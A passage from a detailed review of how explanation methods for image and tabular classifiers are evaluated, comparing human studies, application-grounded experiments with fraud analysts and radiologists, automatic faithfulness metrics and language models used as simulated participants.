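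| Kares and colleagues | Estimate accuracy for a class | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LIME | 166 | Grad-CAM beat both | 2.2 and 3.2 points, 0.4 and 0.6 SD |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Name an object, choose a map | MorphoSHAP (own method), Grad-CAM, ShapBPT, PartitionSHAP | 43 | Grad-CAM slightly ahead in naming, MorphoSHAP preferred | 2.0 points, 60.1% against 15.2% |
| Rashid and colleagues | Rank four maps | ShapBPT (own method), Grad-CAM, LIME and one other | 20 | ShapBPT preferred | 51% of first places, against 33% for Grad-CAM |

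### How far the winner depends on the dataset and the task

Colin and colleagues provide the best evidence that the dataset matters, because they kept the task and the six methods the same. However, they changed the classifier along with the photographs, so their result reflects the combined effect of both changes. The dog experiment supports the same conclusion for other kinds of explanation, since nearest neighbours helped with everyday objects but misled people who could not tell the breeds apart.

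It is harder to tell how much the task matters. Kares and colleagues used the same type of network as Colin and colleagues used in their fox experiment, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM was the best of three methods in the Kares experiment but scored lowest of six in the Colin experiment. The tasks differed, but so did the classes and the other methods tested. Kares and colleagues drew 12 classes at random, while Colin and colleagues chose two that the network often confuses, and Grad-CAM was the only method in both experiments. Im and colleagues gave the same people two tasks, but their groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

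To separate the two influences, researchers would need to test the same methods on several datasets, with at least two tasks on each. At the $50 per method and dataset that Colin and colleagues paid, eight arms, two datasets and two tasks would cost about $1,600, but that would pay for only 30 people per arm. With the spread of scores in the husky experiment, a comparison between two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points, and correcting for multiple comparisons would lower that chance. A method could be consistently 3 or 4 points better than the others and still go undetected. The experiments so far rule out a method that is far better than the others everywhere, but not one with a small general advantage.

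Some researchers also chose which methods to test by how their maps looked. Alqaraawi and colleagues dropped LIME after a pilot because most people preferred the outlines that LRP draws. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps looked too noisy to be useful, and Im and colleagues chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM partly for their simple maps. Yet in the leaf experiment, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were two of the three methods that significantly helped people. Choosing methods by appearance can therefore exclude a useful one before anyone has measured how well people work with it.

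The husky result is a poor reason for the wildlife charity to choose Grad-CAM unless the charity suspects that its classifier relies on the background. Telling two similar warblers apart is more like the fox and dog-breed tasks, where maps did not help. Photographs of reference birds might help volunteers more, but the dog experiment suggests that they could also make a wrong label more convincing. The charity would have to test both maps and reference photographs on its own images, with volunteers whose knowledge of birds matches that of the people who will do the work.

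## Whether results on simple tasks carry over to real work

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to predict a classifier's output, estimate its accuracy or name an object in a picture. Few people do these things at work. Some researchers therefore accept only application-grounded evidence, which comes from intended users doing real work. If they are right, the wildlife charity could run a faultless forward-simulation test and still install the wrong map.

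### The case for testing only real work

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that people rarely need to predict a model's output, so being good at predicting it is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with the model's help. For example, a factory worker can use a heatmap to find a missing component without knowing what score the model will give the next product. A fraud analyst might predict a model's scores perfectly and still not know which are wrong.

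Proxy tasks also change what people pay attention to. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who has to predict an AI's decision from an explanation must study the explanation. Someone making a real decision can skim or ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort even in medical diagnosis. A method whose explanations help most when read carefully could therefore do well on the proxy task but fail at work, where few people read them that way.

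Besides real experts, Amarasinghe and colleagues want experiments to have real data, a measure that reflects what the organisation cares about, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. They criticise a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the study had no arm with the model alone, so the improvement could have come entirely from the model.

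### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca and colleagues tested the argument about attention with photographs of meals. They simulated an AI that predicted whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and made it wrong in a quarter of cases. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

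In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers saw 24 plates with their true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 crowd workers judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
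| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

Explanations improved people's decisions. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. People preferred explanations that listed ingredients to those that showed similar plates, but they accepted more wrong recommendations with the ingredient lists. A designer could not have learned from their ratings or the proxy task results that similar plates were better for catching errors.

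The reversal in preferences is convincing, since the gap between the experiments was about 25 points and Buçinca and colleagues replicated the main results of both. The evidence about performance is weaker. The two kinds of explanation tied on overall accuracy in both experiments, so the proxy task result carried over on that measure. They differed only when the AI was wrong, and each person probably saw just three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. Lists of ingredients also differ from pictures of plates far more than a Grad-CAM map differs from a LIME map.

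In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants examine the explanations more closely. But these participants were mostly graduate students and may have differed from the crowd workers in other ways.

The more realistic experiment was also low-level, with participants giving 24 scored answers in about ten minutes. Experimenters can therefore keep trials short and still avoid the problem that Buçinca and colleagues found if they ask people for the decision they would really make instead of a prediction about the AI.

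### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

A large online retailer uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to score payments for the risk of fraud. Software approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and human analysts review those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts review 1,300 past transactions from this middle range.

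The analysts worked in three stages. They reviewed 200 transactions with only the transaction data, another 200 with the data and the model's score, and the remaining 900 with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees), with each method used for 300 transactions. All explanations had the same format, listing the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

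Jesus and colleagues resampled the data so that about half the transactions were fraudulent, and measured the analysts' accuracy. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with data only, 51.0% with the model's score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The paper presents the results with explanations as an improvement over the score alone, but also reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate but slowest with data only, taking 59.5 seconds per decision, compared with 44.6 seconds with the score and 43.0 to 50.3 with explanations.

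Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same retailer, analysts and attribution methods, but new transactions for each analyst. They made five main changes:

- 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue.
- The main outcome was the money lost through wrong decisions.
- Analysts could escalate a transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
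- Two placebo arms showed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the number of cents in the price.
- Every arm had 500 transactions.

### Counting errors in dollars

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but a missed fraud usually costs the retailer more than a blocked customer, and an error on a $1,000 order costs more than one on a $10 order. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

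$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{blocked}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

The three $V$s are the total values of the legitimate orders that analysts blocked, the frauds they missed, and all legitimate orders. The other symbols are estimates from the retailer's data and the analysts' experience:

- $\lambda = 3$: a customer's future orders are worth three times the present one.
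- $\beta = 0.5$: a blocked customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the order.
- $\delta = 0.1$: a blocked customer has a 10% chance of never coming back.
- $\alpha = 3$: a missed fraud costs three times its value, through lost goods, penalties and the further fraud it attracts. (The paper prints this as −3, but it enters the formula as a positive loss.)

Each dollar of blocked legitimate orders therefore costs $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$ dollars, and each dollar of missed fraud costs 3.

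Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each review 20 orders of $100, 17 legitimate and three fraudulent. The possible revenue is $17 \times 4 \times 100 = 6{,}800$ dollars. Ana catches two of the three frauds and blocks three legitimate orders. Ben approves every order.

| | Accuracy | Loss | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 3 × $80 + 1 × $300 = $540 | 7.9% |
| Ben | 85% | 3 × $300 = $900 | 13.2% |

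Ben is more accurate, but he costs the retailer far more. The measure is also sensitive to single large orders. If the fraud Ana missed had been worth $1,000 instead of $100, her regret would have been 47.6%.

### No clear benefit in the second study

| Shown to the analysts | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
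| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

No explanation significantly reduced dollar regret or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the real explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret, because they blocked fewer legitimate orders but missed more fraud than with the score alone. Approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any arm.

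Explanations also slowed analysts down. SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant differences. These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction. When analysts first saw the score, they escalated 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%, and the resulting drop in penalties accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds they saved.

The analysts still felt more confident with LIME, giving the highest confidence rating to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had the score alone. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations as much poorer information, but their decisions were about as good when they used them.

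Explanations may still be useful to the retailer, because the study would probably not have detected one that cut losses by a fifth. With 500 transactions per arm, the standard error of a difference in dollar regret would be about 1.7 points even if every order had the same value. The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of at least about 4 points, which is nearly half the total loss. Order values varied, which made it less precise still.

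### What could explain the different conclusions

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from the earlier ones and attribute this to their more realistic design. They say Jesus and colleagues found that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues did not claim this. The contrast is therefore smaller than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, but the accuracy figures do look different, and some of the design changes account for this better than others.

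The fraud rate affects accuracy even if analysts behave the same way. Analysts approved most transactions in both studies, so they made more errors when half the transactions were fraudulent. The first study published its rates of caught fraud and blocked legitimate orders, so readers can recalculate its accuracy for 15% fraud.

| Shown to the analysts | First study, as published | First study, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second study |
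|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

After this correction, four of the five arms in the first study are within 3 points of their results in the second. The fifth arm, in which analysts saw only the score, is 10 points lower in the first study than in the second. The explanations seemed to help in the first study mainly because the analysts did so badly with the score alone.

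Explanations still appear to help when the first study's results are converted to dollar regret. Assuming 15% fraud and equal order values, its error rates would give a regret of 13.8% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations. The escalation option can't explain much of this apparent benefit either, because analysts used it for only about 2% to 3% of transactions in these arms.

The remaining possible causes of the 10-point gap are chance and the high fraud rate. The first study had only about 200 decisions with the score alone, and the gap is about two and a half standard errors, which would be unusual for a single comparison chosen in advance but less so for the largest of five. The fraud rate may also have changed the analysts' behaviour. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds may judge poorly when half the cases are fraudulent. To separate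 these causes, researchers would have to assign the fraud rate at random.

Both studies ran their arms in a fixed order, so practice effects complicate the results. In the second study, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists. At least some analysts also made an effort to check the features in the explanations, which they might not have done on a normal day. Even an application-grounded study can therefore make people read closely what they would otherwise skim.

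### Heatmaps that helped experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which experts did benefit from explanations. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. All of them saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

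| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers, defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiologists, balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists, lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faulty cases and on sound ones. It suits these images because only 14% had a defect or lesion, and someone who approved everything would score 50%. The heatmaps did not significantly slow anyone down.

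The two groups gained for different reasons. Factory workers with heatmaps found more defects and overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, so their whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of healthy X-rays. They also overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors. The heatmaps seem mainly to have made radiologists more likely to agree with an AI that was usually right.

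Heatmaps may help inspectors more than lists of features help fraud analysts. Once a heatmap highlights a missing component, a worker can compare that spot with the reference image and see whether the AI is right. An analyst who learns that a billing address raised the fraud score still has to decide whether the customer is honest. The retailer's analysts also saw only cases where the model's prediction was uncertain.

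The experiments had no placebo heatmap, so part of the gain could have come from people looking more closely at the images. In each setting, the experiments also compared only one kind of heatmap with no heatmap, so the results show that a heatmap can help but not which attribution method to choose.

Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with lay people from Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for the lay people and 7.7 points for the factory workers, a difference well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that a result from lay people can carry over to experts when both do the same task, at least if the task needs little specialist knowledge. The comparison doesn't test whether a result carries over from one task to another.

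### Real experts and a confounded comparison

Realistic studies can still have ordinary design problems. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients. They worked with an AI that only suggested events, or with a transparent version that also showed attributions, confidence scores and its decision threshold. In some conditions they had the AI from the start, and in others they used it to review their own finished work.

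Kraft and colleagues' main result is that transparency improved performance by about 30% in the review condition. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true events that people found with the share of their marks that were correct. They then divided each person's score by the score the AI achieved alone on the same recording.

| Review condition | Professional with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
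|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent AI | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AI without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Without the division, the improvement is only about 13%. The rest comes from the AI's poorer performance on the recording in the transparent condition. Each condition used one recording, the same for all eight professionals, so even the 13% may reflect an easier patient. Kraft and colleagues varied the order of the conditions, but that does not correct for differences between patients, because the transparent condition always used the same patient's recording. The transparent version also added several features at once, so the result would not show what the attributions contributed even if the recordings had been equally difficult.

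The result also depended on which answers were counted as correct. The professionals' scores rose from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI's help when measured against the labels used to train the AI, but stayed at 0.57 when measured against a consensus of the professionals and the original labels. The AI had moved people towards the labels it was trained on, which is useful to a clinic that wants consistency but does not clearly improve diagnosis. Seven of the eight professionals said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

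### Ranking methods and proving their worth

Researchers who use simple tasks can reply that the fraud and factory studies mainly tested something else, which is whether an explanation is worth adding to a particular job. An engineer who has already decided to show a saliency map wants to know which of several similar methods to use. A simple task can show this if it ranks the methods correctly, even if it greatly overstates how much they help.

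Whether the order carries over depends largely on attention. Suppose Grad-CAM raises accuracy by 10 points when people study the map and LIME by 6, and neither has any effect when people ignore it. The benefit at work is then the share of cases in which people study the map, multiplied by this effect:

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task, everyone studies the map | 10 points | 6 points | Grad-CAM |
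| At work, people study 40% of both kinds of map | 4 points | 2.4 points | Grad-CAM |
| At work, people study 30% of Grad-CAM maps and 60% of LIME maps | 3 points | 3.6 points | LIME |

If people pay equal attention to both methods, the methods rank the same on real work as on the simple task, and only the gap between them shrinks. The simple task is then the better choice, because detecting a gap of 4 points takes about a sixth as many people as detecting one of 1.6 points. Similar maps in the same display probably get similar attention, so this argument is strongest for the comparisons Suresh and colleagues had in mind and much weaker for explanations as different as those Buçinca and colleagues compared.

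The ranking of methods can also change if the simple task requires different information from the real one, much as it changed between the husky and leaf tasks in Colin and colleagues' experiment. The reply is therefore more convincing for a task taken from the job, such as judging whether a label is correct, than for forward simulation.

Using simple tasks to screen out attribution methods could reject useful ones if, as Amarasinghe and colleagues argue, people don't need to predict a model to use it well. Such screening assumes that a method that fails under ideal conditions will also fail in real work. None of these studies tested the same methods on both a proxy task and real work, so they cannot show how often screening would reject a useful method.

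### A study that would settle the question

A direct test would compare the same two attribution methods on a simple task and in real work, with the same model, display and kind of user. Researchers would randomly assign each user to one of the methods and to either their normal job or a simple task (forward simulation or judging single predictions). In the real-work part, another group should use the model without explanations, and another should see placebo explanations.

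One workplace would not be enough, because two methods have a 50% chance of finishing in the same order by luck. With ten workplaces, the order would agree in nine or more only about 1% of the time if the simple task had no predictive value. Researchers could also use the size of each difference by fitting

$$d_{\text{work}} = a + b\,d_{\text{simple}}$$

where each $d$ is the difference between the two methods in one workplace. If $b$ is near zero, the simple task does not predict the result at work. A $b$ of 0.4 with an $a$ near zero would mean that the better method usually stays better but its lead shrinks by 60%. Random error in $d_{\text{simple}}$ pulls the estimate of $b$ towards zero, so the simple experiments would have to be large or the analysis would have to correct for this.

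Researchers could test the argument about attention by asking some of the people doing real work to examine the map before every decision. If the simple task predicts their results but not those of people who are free to ignore the map, attention is the likely reason for the difference.

Such a study would need many workers. In Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment, the estimated effect had a standard error of 2.2 points with 48 workers. On that basis, detecting a 3-point difference between two similar heatmaps would take about 200 workers, but no more than 56 were available on the shift. The wildlife charity would be much easier to start with, because its real work consists of short decisions about single photographs. It could randomly assign volunteers to Grad-CAM or LIME for a season, mix photographs with known species into their normal queue, and compare the results with those of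 other volunteers who do forward simulation.

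## Whether metrics or simulated users can replace participants

A trial with volunteers takes a season, and the charity would have to repeat it whenever it changed its classifier. Two substitutes could give an answer within hours. An automatic metric is a score that a program computes from the map and the classifier. A simulated user is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer in place of a participant.

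Metrics and simulated users are far cheaper than participants. Kares and colleagues paid 175 participants £6 each, about £1,050 in all, to compare three methods on one classifier. For *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings with a language model for about $7. At that price, a researcher can test many methods on many datasets, which no experiment with people has done. A program also gives the same score every time, and it doesn't get tired or learn from one method to the next.

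Besides cost, another argument for replacing participants is that they see the photograph and the map but not what happens inside the network. A map that neatly outlines a bird looks convincing to them whether or not the classifier used the bird.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels. If a method shows what a network has learned, its maps should change in both tests.

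Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the upper layers contained only random numbers, but Guided Backpropagation's maps kept the outlines of the object. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier. This fits the nearly identical maps that Guided Backpropagation produced for the cat and the dog.

A preference survey would never reveal this problem, because people see maps only from the trained network. An experiment with scored answers and a placebo arm might reveal it, but only as a lack of benefit, which could have many other causes.

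Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images and labels confounds the tests' results, because two networks' maps can look alike owing to the task rather than a defect in the method. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the task. A method that fails on one dataset is therefore suspect but not necessarily defective. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass the first test, because its maps would change whenever the weights changed, even though the maps would be meaningless.

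Experiments from 2026 also found that attributions follow visually salient features regardless of what the model has learned. If a heatmap highlights a bright ring on a bird's leg, a volunteer may conclude that the classifier relies on rings, even though the ring might get high scores in any network. People have trouble noticing this because bright objects attract their attention too. A developer can check for the problem by training one classifier on photographs where the ring predicts the species and another on photographs where it doesn't, then comparing the heatmaps.

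If real attributions partly follow salience, they overlap with placebo maps of striking regions, such as those Colin and colleagues used in experiments with people. This overlap may be one reason why Grad-CAM was only half a point ahead of a map made without reference to the classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

### Deletion, insertion and localisation

**Deletion** removes pixels in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the classifier's probability for the class after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ of $K$ steps and $F_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the score is the average

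$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} F_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. Suppose a program divides a photograph of a mallard into four patches and blackens them one at a time. In the order given by one map, the probability of "mallard" goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.34. In the order given by another, it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.56. The first order blackened the patches that mattered to the classifier sooner.

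**Insertion** works in the opposite direction. It starts with a blurred photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good.

**Localisation** metrics compare the map with a box a person drew around the object. The energy pointing game computes the share of total attribution that falls inside the box. This test is sensible only if the classifier uses the object, and the husky classifier did not.

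### How well the metrics match human results

Kares and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues found that localisation scores did not indicate how well people judged predictions with a map, and that Colin and colleagues found no association between fidelity metrics (which include deletion) and a method's usefulness to people. Kares and colleagues then computed seven metrics for the maps their own participants had seen. Bold marks the best value in each row, based on whether they treat higher or lower values as better.

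| Metric | What it measures | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Probability as top pixels return | High | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Probability as top pixels disappear | Low | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between attributions and probability as pixels return | High | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of the map | Low | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
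| Entropy | Spread of the map | Low | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Change in the map after a small change in the image | Low | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Energy pointing game | Share of the map inside the box | High | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation led on four of the seven metrics, but people did best with Grad-CAM. An engineer who chose the method that led on the most metrics would have picked the wrong one for those participants.

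The sparseness row probably marks the wrong direction as better. Sparseness and entropy should both measure how concise a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. In Quantus, the software Kares and colleagues used for this metric, sparseness is a Gini index, which rises as a map concentrates on fewer pixels. If higher values are better, Guided Backpropagation leads on five metrics and Grad-CAM only on insertion, so the metrics match the human result even less well.

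Insertion and deletion also disagree. Guided Backpropagation has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, although both metrics should measure how faithfully a map reflects the model. Its highest attributions lie along edges. Blackening scattered edge pixels produces a picture unlike any training photograph, which may lower the class probability even if those pixels were not evidence for the class.

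Kares and colleagues also tested whether each metric predicted how people's errors varied between object classes within the same method. Twelve of the 21 tests were significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Reversing the expected direction for sparseness changes these counts to seven and five. Deletion and the energy pointing game were the most consistent metrics. When the share of a Grad-CAM map inside the box around the object was 10 points higher, people's estimates of accuracy were about 1.4 points closer to the truth. But the evidence is weak because all these tests depend on the same 12 classes.

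A metric can also predict errors within one method and still rank different methods wrongly. Higher scores on the energy pointing game were associated with smaller errors among people who saw Grad-CAM maps, but the metric wrongly ranked Grad-CAM last of the three methods. This measure of localisation was therefore not a reliable guide here for an engineer choosing between methods.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness to the model matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The sanity checks are a good reason not to use it for audits, however well it scores on deletion, because its maps barely change when most of the network is randomized.

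### Language models in place of participants

Simulated users seem closer to real ones because they do the same task and answer the same questions. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a published experiment by Celar and Byrne with LLMs as the simulated users. The original participants had seen either causal explanations, which state why an outcome occurred, or counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. Some judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, a familiar subject, and others judged whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's output and stated their confidence.

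Seven language models repeated the three tasks. The original analysis had nine statistical results, three for each task: the effect of the explanation, the effect of familiarity and their interaction. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each reproduced six. Qwen reproduced all the results for prediction but did poorly on confidence.

Six matches out of nine is weak evidence, because a model with an even chance of matching each result would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tried several models and settings. Agreement with people also depended on the settings. It tended to be better when models kept their earlier answers in memory. Averaging repeated runs improved it in 11 of 14 cases and left it unchanged in the other three. Without human results to compare with, a researcher wouldn't know which settings to choose.

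Poché and colleagues used language models for forward simulation of text classifiers. They tested concept-based explanations, which describe a model's reasoning through higher-level ideas instead of single words or pixels.

When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", the explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the language model could classify the inputs without using them. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly helped.

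Poché and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with two versions of Gemini 1.5 on a subset of the settings. All three models put the same method first, and each Gemini ranking of the seven conditions differed from GPT-4o mini's only in the order of two adjacent conditions. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one language model, but not that people would produce the same ranking, which Poché and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved. Language models learn from similar text, so they can easily share a bias that people don't have.

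### When a simulated ranking is safe

Kenny and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when a simulated ranking will match a human one. Let $\mu_H(\xi)$ be people's average score with explanation $\xi$ and $\mu_M(\xi)$ the simulated users' average. The difference between them is the calibration error $\epsilon(\xi)$:

$$\mu_M(\xi) = \mu_H(\xi) + \epsilon(\xi)$$

For two explanations $i$ and $j$, the simulated ranking is sure to be right if

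$$|\epsilon(\xi_i) - \epsilon(\xi_j)| < |\mu_H(\xi_i) - \mu_H(\xi_j)|$$

The two calibration errors can be large, but they must differ by less than the human scores do. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two inaccurate thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar.

In the bird example, people judge 66% of labels correctly with Grad-CAM and 62% with LIME, a gap of 4 points. The table shows three possible sets of simulated results.

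| Error with Grad-CAM | Error with LIME | Simulated scores | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | +15 | 81% and 77% | Right |
| +12 | +17 | 78% and 79% | Wrong |
| +17 | +12 | 83% and 74% | Right, but the gap is exaggerated |

In the first row, both errors are large but they cancel. In the second, they differ by 5 points, more than the human gap, and the order reverses. The third row also breaks the condition, but the order is right because the errors happen to increase the better method's lead. The condition is therefore sufficient for the right order, but not necessary.

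Similar methods have the smallest gaps in human results, so even a small error can reverse their order. Suppose the difference between two calibration errors varies across comparisons, following a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented value). The chance of getting the order right is then 98% for a human gap of 10 points, 88% for 6, 79% for 4 and 66% for 2. Gaps of 4 and 2 points are typical between attribution methods.

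Similar methods may also have similar calibration errors, which would help. If a language model overestimates how well people read any heatmap, the error largely cancels when both arms show heatmaps. However, the errors may not converge as fast as the human scores do. A vision model might read LIME's sharp patches much better than Grad-CAM's soft blobs, while people read both about equally well. A researcher also can't check the condition without human data, because both sides of it contain people's scores.

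Collecting more simulated answers doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses recovered 93.4% of the comparisons in a model's full results, and 300 recovered 96.7%. These figures measure how quickly a language model's own ranking stabilizes, not how often it matches the human ranking.

Their argument also explicitly assumes that the explanations being compared are structurally distinct, such as a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same photograph are not distinct in this sense, so the assumption does not hold for the comparisons for which Suresh and colleagues recommend A/B experiments.

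### Fourteen models and five human studies

Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies for 14 language models, most of which can also read images. They measured agreement with Spearman's $\rho$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Study | Human result | Average $\rho$ | Models with positive $\rho$ | Models with 95% interval above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
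| Film recommendations | Ratings of six explanations | 0.76 | 14 | 13 |
| Teaching a hidden rule | Counterfactual, then causal, then no explanation | 0.71 | 13 | 11 |
| Relying on an AI's advice about incomes | Similar cases, then no AI, then LIME | 0.67 | 14 | 8 |
| Improving a diabetes model | Hybrid, then data-centric, then model-centric dashboard | 0.57 | 12 | 5 |
| Advice to rejected loan applicants | Less willingness to follow costlier plans | 0.51 | 14 | 14 |

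The overall average was 0.65. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini, and newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, the newest models tested from their respective companies, scored 0.71 and 0.61. Claude's score was lower partly because it ranked the diabetes dashboards nearly backwards. Kenny and colleagues did not test any Gemini models, and they used GPT-6 Astra only to label written answers, not as a simulated user.

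The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the studies ranked only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders have a $\rho$ of at least 0.5 with any given ranking, so a random order would reach 0.5 half the time. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, more than the two or three expected by chance. However, results from models made by the same company are hardly independent.

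In the teaching study, people learned about blood alcohol, while the simulated users, which were language models, learned an artificial rule about features called X1 to X5. Everyone saw five labelled examples, and the counterfactual condition added five more with the opposite label. People's scores were close, at 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so the study seems to contradict the idea that small human gaps are difficult for simulated users to reproduce. But a language model could reproduce the human order just by doing better with more information. Neither of two heatmaps of the same photograph would have such an obvious advantage.

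For the diabetes dashboards, the human ranking is uncertain because the published *EXMOS* figures do not support the hybrid dashboard's lead over the data-centric one. Simulated users who reversed that order would score lower for missing a difference that may not exist. Kenny and colleagues also used a coarse score, judging each change to the diabetes model on 116 records. In a sample of the language models' fourth attempts, nearly half of the new best scores came from getting one more record right.

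Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more language models tended to agree with the human result when the human gap was larger ($\rho = 0.54$). We would expect this from the ranking condition, although 14 of the comparisons come from the film study and share the same six explanations.

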